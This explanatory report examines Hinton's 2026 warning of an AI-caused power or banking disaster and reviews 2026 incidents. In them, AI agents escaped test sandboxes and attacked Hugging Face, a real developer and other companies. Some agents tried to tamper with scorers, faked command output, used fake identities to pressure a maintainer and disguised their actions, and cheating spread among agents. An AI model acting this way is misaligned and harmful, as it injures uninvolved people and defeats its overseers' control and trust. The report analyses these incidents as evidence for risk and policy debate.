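# Geoffrey Hinton's warning of a Chernobyl-scale AI incident in 2026 or 2027

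## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and what he warned of in November 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on artificial neural networks helped make today's artificial intelligence possible. In a Guardian interview published on 3 November 2026, he said that the world would see AI's equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident by the end of 2027. He had in mind a large power outage, or a week in which the financial system does not work. He thought a disaster of that size might finally lead governments to take the dangers of AI seriously.

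A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strengths of the connections a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples. What the network learns is stored in these strengths rather than in rules written by hand. The chatbots of 2026 run on very large neural networks. Hinton and John J. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that made it possible for machines to learn in this way, according to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026). Hinton, who is 78, has worked at the University of Toronto and at Google, which he left in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He also co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which hosts a public lecture series under his name.

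Hinton admits in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) that for most of their careers he and his colleagues assumed neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. His prize is strong evidence that he understands how these systems learn, but much weaker evidence that he understands substations, bank payment systems or what parliaments do after a disaster. The Chernobyl warning depends on all of these.

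### The statements of November 2026

Hinton spoke in public at least four times that month, and news reports often conflate these occasions. He made the Chernobyl comparison in the first, the Guardian interview of Tuesday 3 November. In the same interview he said that humanity might have been "better off" without AI, and TechRadar used the remark as the headline of *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* (2026). He also said that AI could lead to "radical abundance" and that he was not a "doomer".

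The Hinton Lectures followed in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November. According to the programme in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, Hinton introduced the first evening and joined an on-stage conversation on the last. Paul Christiano lectured on all three nights. He runs the Alignment Research Center and earlier, at OpenAI, developed the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened the first lecture by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. A reader who sees that warning under a photograph of Hinton could easily attribute it to him, but it is Christiano's, and it concerns a different and far larger event than a failure of the power supply. Hinton spoke in Toronto about control. He asked how people could supervise a system much more intelligent than they are, and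 compared this to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

On Friday 13 November, Hinton was in Dublin for the first summit on AI held by the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, lists two outside speakers, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that both joined the discussion. Hinton's warning there went beyond power failures. He said humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI, as reported in the headline of Burne (2026), *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*. Ten days earlier, he had predicted that it would take a catastrophe to make world leaders pay attention, but these 27 leaders heard him without one. Hearing him did not commit them to legislate,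 however, and Stanciuc describes an agenda that put competitiveness first and centred on Europe's attempt to catch up with the United States and China.

The fourth statement was an interview with Channel 4 News in Britain. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, published on 20 November, Kennedy (2026) dates the interview to earlier that week. Despite its headline, the article is mainly about superintelligence and whether AI could exterminate humanity, and Hinton gave that outcome "a significant chance".

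### The wording of the warning

*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hinton as telling the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He added that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". The period he named ends on 31 December 2027, just under fourteen months after the day of publication.

Hinton stated flatly that the event will happen ("we'll see"), and the quoted words include no probability. He used "may" only about its effect on people. Several outlets instead hedged whether the event would happen. EconoTimes, for instance, reported that Hinton believes a major incident "could" occur this year or next, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

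He described two kinds of incident. One is an attack with AI that disrupts the electricity supply and, in his words, "causes a massive brownout". In a brownout, the voltage drops or part of the demand goes unmet, so lights dim and some equipment stops. Some reports instead described a blackout, in which the supply fails completely. Landymore allows that the attack could come from AI systems acting on their own or from people directing them. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *AI教父辛顿* (2026), mentions only hackers who use AI.

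The other incident is a week-long outage of the financial system. The English quotations are less clear on this part than on the brownout, and the reports disagree on how the two incidents are related. Landymore describes a brownout that takes down the world's financial system. EconoTimes treats the outage as a separate event, as does InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026), a Ukrainian report that calls it another possible scenario. TechRadar also joins the two with an "or", so the separate reading has better support. On that reading, either incident would fulfil Hinton's forecast, whereas on Landymore's the brownout would also have to bring down the financial system.

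Hinton said "we could recover from" such an event, but that it would make "them" take notice, meaning "world leaders other than Trump". OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's companies all have their headquarters in the United States, so Trump, whom Hinton expects to stay unmoved, heads the government with the most direct power over them.

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over a large part of Europe. *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., explains that Hinton's comparison refers to the political effect of a disaster, and neither of the scenarios involves a reactor. He means a breakdown so grave that it could force the world's leaders to take the technology's dangers seriously. An "AI Chernobyl" is therefore an AI-caused disaster large enough to make governments act, whatever the number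 of deaths or the financial damage.

Hinton paired Chernobyl with an earlier nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. He compares that accident to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident like this, which does recoverable harm and reveals a larger danger. Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but July 2026 to the end of 2027 is less than a year and a half. The nuclear comparison therefore illustrates the order in which Hinton expects things to happen but doesn't support his date.

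### AI agents and other basic terms

Most of the argument depends on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. If someone needs to travel to a wedding in another city, a chatbot can suggest a train. An agent can book it by opening the railway's website, comparing departures, filling in the passenger's details and paying with a stored card, then add the journey to the calendar. If the site rejects the card, the agent looks for another way to pay. This persistence is most of what makes it useful, but it can also lead the agent to do things nobody authorized, such as paying from a colleague's account after finding the password, if nobody had thought to forbid that. Field reports that Hinton said in Toronto, more generally, that a system producing answers people like does not necessarily pursue the goals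 they intended.

The most capable AI models available at a given time are called frontier models. Before releasing one, a company tests it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach outside systems. These tests are good evidence of the model's later behaviour only if it behaves the same way in the sandbox as it does after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this in doubt because the model may behave differently during a test.

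To disrupt a region's power supply, an attacker has to reach a power company's operational technology. These are the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as the device that opens a circuit breaker in a substation. An intruder can do a great deal of damage on the company's office computers, which handle email, documents and invoices, without affecting the flow of electricity.

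Hinton expects a disaster to be what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. An event can meet this definition even if no legislation follows or the legislation is poor. One law governments could pass is pre-release approval, which would bar a company from releasing a model until an independent body has accepted evidence of its safety.

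Hinton's larger fear, which he voiced in Dublin and on Channel 4, involves superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Superintelligence could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Kennedy describes the complete form of this process, with no human intervention, and reports that Hinton thinks it is close. The Chernobyl warning does not depend on superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, because a much less capable agent could cause a power failure if it were good enough at breaking into computers.

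### Five claims in one warning

Taken together, Hinton's remarks to the Guardian make five claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The most basic claim is that AI can cause an incident of this size. For that to be true, an AI system, acting alone or used by someone, has to be able to break into a well-defended network, get from there to the machines that control electricity or payments, and do damage that the operators cannot undo within hours.

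Hinton's date, by contrast, is a prediction that anyone will be able to check on 1 January 2028. The result will be clear only in extreme cases. A week without card payments or bank transfers across several countries would plainly count if investigators traced it to AI. An afternoon's brownout in one region probably would not, and Hinton did not specify how severe an incident must be to count. Someone could also accept that AI can cause such an incident but reject the date, since a feasible event may still take ten years to happen.

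The expectation that a disaster would make governments act is also a causal claim, but about politics. It is conditional, so a 2027 without a disaster would not refute it, and the evidence has to come from what governments did after other disasters. Some governments have begun to act without a disaster. Antipov (2026), in *У человечества может появиться второй Чернобыль*, a report on a Russian computer-security site, mentions an international meeting that the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway organised in late October, and counts it among the first steps towards common regulation.

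Madsen quotes Hinton as saying that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI understand the risks but do not care, and would rather make money. This implies that the companies will not hold back if left to themselves. Hinton seems to blame this partly on the executives' character, and Antipov reports that he does not trust Altman at all. He also seems to blame competition, both among the American companies and between them and China. If competition is the stronger cause, replacing the executives would not solve the problem, because their successors would face the same pressure.

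Hinton wants AI models to be tested like medicines. Antipov explains that drug manufacturers in the United States must show that a new product is safe and effective before selling it. Hinton would similarly require AI developers to give independent experts convincing evidence that a new model's benefits outweigh its possible harms. A company that could not do so could not release the model. He also prefers international safety standards to voluntary self-control. The case for this proposal depends on whether the tests would catch dangerous models and on the drawbacks of delaying releases. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2027, Hinton will have been wrong about the date, but the case for testing will be largely unchanged.

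## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or tried to break into computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the agents' tasks. Most of the known incidents happened while a company or a government institute was testing how well the agents could hack. The best-documented incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Hinton likens to Three Mile Island.

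### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several of its models with ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal-only research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol played a smaller part.

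The isolation had begun to fail two months earlier. During training runs in May, agents left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some used the same service to reach the internet. By 4 July their traffic had taken the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. On 8 July an agent set up a new message board after deciding that its task had no legitimate solution.

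METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that more than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours, and that about 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet on 10 July. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control in several groups of servers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions in the campaign over roughly four and a half days.

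The agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the agents' activity on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and the company announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and its staff connected it to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet, in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI also has monitors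 that check a model's written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Within four hours the agents had a cheat that produced the right flags for ExploitGym. But some of them had read the research paper behind the test and reasoned that the automatic scorer might also check how they had obtained the flags. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computers that the group could share. OpenAI's internal version of the scorer never checked how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

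The investigators took these reasons from the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which does not always include the actual causes of its behavior. The investigation was also brief. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly examined a single week of activity, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of the full report. For activity before and after that week, the investigators relied on OpenAI's account.

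Some agents read the message board and left. One reasoned that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because its instructions did not cover an outside company, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also experimented with faking the output of their own commands to fool the scorer. The investigators found such fakes in more than 7% of the transcripts they had. All the examples they saw were crude tests, and they judged that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

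### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's later disclosures

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In late July OpenAI presented the Hugging Face breach as an isolated event and said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

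By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before the break-in that made the subject famous. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The cases vary too much in seriousness for the totals to mean much. The public also hears of these incidents weeks or months late, so anyone judging Hinton's forecast is probably working from an incomplete list.

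### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the last week of July. It had asked agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

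UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 detected that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a code-sharing platform. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent then searched GitHub for a project that it believed supplied software to the machine. The project it chose belonged to developers with no link to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

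A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being careful. CNN's Liu and Gold quote the institute as saying it had never before seen deception this severe "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world".

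According to AISI, the agent was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution and left the agent no permitted way to succeed. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. Mythos 5 also called the people it was attacking "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the incident looks more like a misunderstanding than a disregard for other people.

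Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing could reach a real target. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. With sixteen additions, it still attacked in every sample. Even when the summary also contained a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

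The model could state the correct answer and still act against it, so a mistaken belief can hardly explain this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model uses bad arguments to justify continuing. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI too, though many human programmers use such assistants. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it realised someone might be testing it.

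Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that affected real people and organisations. Constantin reports that the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as people intend, including within the limits they set. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty".

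### Four break-ins by other Claude agents

Anthropic had found similar cases in its own tests. Its assessment of four incidents describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access but did have it because of a configuration error. The results were more damaging than at AISI. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

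These cases triggered no alarms. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the motive. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output, without the story leading up to it, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Unlike in AISI's replays, unambiguous evidence did make Mythos 5 stop.

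### Why the agents did it

These investigations all trace the break-ins to agents trying too hard to complete a task or to get a good score for it. None found an agent aiming to cause harm for its own sake.

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely. The agent may learn to fool the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead broke through the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found this sort of elaborate cheating becoming more frequent in a training run that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and the training went on to reinforce the cheating.

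That is good evidence about one model, but the explanation does not clearly apply to Claude. Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause. It found examples in training, but if the grading had been rewarding them, their rate should have risen as training went on, and it did not.

A second possible cause is that the agents were too persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that stops and reports that a task seems impossible has no reason to break into anyone's servers, but these agents seldom gave up, and the ones that caused most of the damage used enormous amounts of reasoning on each attempt. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, but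 this is difficult because customers pay for persistence.

The message board adds a third possibility, that agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

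When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's previous submission, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

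Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once a record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

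This resembles what happened on OpenAI's message board, where a working cheat and a "GO" from a stranger were enough to get other agents to join in. The comparison is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and gaming a test is very different from breaking into a company. The cheating also did not always continue. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models differed too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

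Break-ins don't require copying, because a Claude agent working alone carried out each of Anthropic's four. Working in a group seems to increase the scale of an attack. One stuck agent at OpenAI would have had only its own discoveries to work with, whereas each of the 700 that joined the attack could start from what the others had found.

### How far this supports a blackout or a banking failure

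These cases may not reflect how agents behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all asked their agents to hack something and had all removed protections that customers' versions carry. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software in place. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents in its own tests. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Programmer Willison (2026) held the testers responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

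The targets were also unlike those in Hinton's scenarios. The agents got into a platform for AI models, a health data portal, a few companies' databases and some online accounts. No report of these incidents describes an agent reaching the operational technology of a power company or the systems that settle payments between banks. In the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Strong passwords should help against such techniques, but not against the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

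The agents were not trying to cause disruption either, since a power cut would not have helped them learn how ExploitGym was scored. But an agent can break things without meaning to. OpenAI's package service went down on 4 July because so many agents were using it for their own purposes, and Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records while looking for a flag. An agent that strayed into a grid operator's network could do similar accidental damage, possibly including a blackout. The extent of the damage would depend on how well the controls are separated from the rest of the network and on what the human operators can override.

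Although the agents' assignments were artificial tests, the people affected were real, and nobody had chosen them as targets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI used language similar to Hinton's, describing the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The argument from safeguards also has a weakness, because safeguards work only where someone has switched them on, and three of the organisations that know most about these risks ran agents without them in the same summer. UK AISI, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), adds that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, so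 the question of when models overstep will arise well outside laboratories.

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence for one part of Hinton's warning, that a group of agents can break into a technology company's network, spread through it and stay for days without any person choosing the target. There is much weaker evidence that agents could move from an office or cloud network to the machines that deliver electricity or settle payments, and then cause lasting damage. An accidental disaster would also need an agent whose task happened to lead it to those machines, whereas a human attacker could send one there deliberately.

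## What AI adds to a cyberattack

An attacker who wants to cut off a region's electricity or halt a bank's payments first has to break into the power company's or bank's computers. Such an attack usually has four stages. The attacker looks for a weakness, such as a software flaw or a leaked password. The attacker then uses it to enter the network, often through an unimportant machine like a receptionist's laptop. Next, the attacker moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions until they give control of the computers that matter. Finally, the attacker uses that control to do damage, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or switching something off.

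AI makes the search for weaknesses much faster. People find it dull to check every account, web page and device that a large company has connected to the internet, so they skip some, but an AI agent can check them all. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

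Breaking into a network and moving through it used to take a skilled person, who read the result of each step and decided on the next. Attack software built around an AI agent can now make many of these decisions. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains that the operator sets a goal and the software pursues it against many targets at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks.

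The frameworks reduce the skill needed in the middle of an attack more than the skill needed at the end. A thief who gets inside a network only has to copy files, but someone who wants to cause a power failure has to know what each controller does and how the operators will react. There is little evidence that AI can supply this knowledge.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company's office network. Another, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability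 is speeding past earlier projections*.

Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to the power failure Hinton describes. But both networks were small and undefended, as AISI notes. The model also started inside them, so it did not have to find a way in. The success rate is probably out of date, because newer models are much better at hacking.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a research company, not a power plant. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. It gave the models no login details, only the goal of taking control of the Windows computers in the research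 division.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The price matters as much as the success rate because a criminal who pays $168 per attempt can try hundreds of targets, while one who has to hire a skilled hacker for several days will choose targets carefully.

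The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants fuller access.

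The models succeeded in all twelve attempts, but the test conditions limit what that result shows. A configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, roughly as if someone had already broken in. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the computers lacked the updates issued since September. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer mistakes to exploit but less to search through. AISI nevertheless considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guide might improve it.

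Results on real software and hardware were more uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, gives the model's success rate as 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14–17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

AI models' hacking abilities have repeatedly improved faster than AISI estimated. The institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

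### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no staff to investigate alarms, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. An exercise that CISA described in August suggests how much such staff matter. CISA's red team, which attacks organisations with their consent to test their defences, used the same methods against a government services body and a water company at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the team got into both.

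Staff at the water company caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government body, thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. Nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. Starks reports that the water company's staff stopped the attempts from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the red team eventually took over both networks. The team may have continued after being caught in order to test the later stages.

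The fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A team that reacts within 20 minutes would have had many chances to interrupt it if the model had set off an alarm. The NCSC finds current attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so they would probably set one off, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. For an organisation like the government body, however, a simulation without defenders is fairly realistic.

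AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy only partly meets that goal. Its results are good evidence that a model can find a path through a well-protected network, but much weaker evidence that it could stay there long enough to do serious damage.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) about the attacks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies. Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the work,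 from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

There was no general surge in attacks for most of the following year. As late as 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so even the agency that monitors attacks took some time to see the increase. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC believes that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

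Much of the American evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security. It appeared in July, and attackers were using it by August. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people already had copies. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers.

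On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI to attack critical infrastructure organisations worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes a list of the sectors that ARTEX users have targeted, which includes energy and financial services, the sectors in Hinton's two scenarios. But the FBI named no victims, and CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents without giving a count or separating attempts from successful break-ins.

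Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, had used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several of these attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked the same tool to another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. In the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and oversaw the software.

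Vapor Panda's success rate was below 5%, which is still worthwhile for a spy who can attack 200 organisations with little effort. Hinton's scenarios depend on lasting damage at a few particular companies. These campaigns are therefore strong evidence that AI lets attackers reach more victims, but weak evidence that it lets them shut down a power grid. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals. A state that avoids blacking out a rival because it fears retaliation still has that reason when its tools improve.

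### Patching and the balance between attack and defence

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. According to Martin, Horne also said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

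A fix, or patch, protects only the people who install it. Publishing it also points attackers to the flaw, which remains in every computer without the update. In 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure*.

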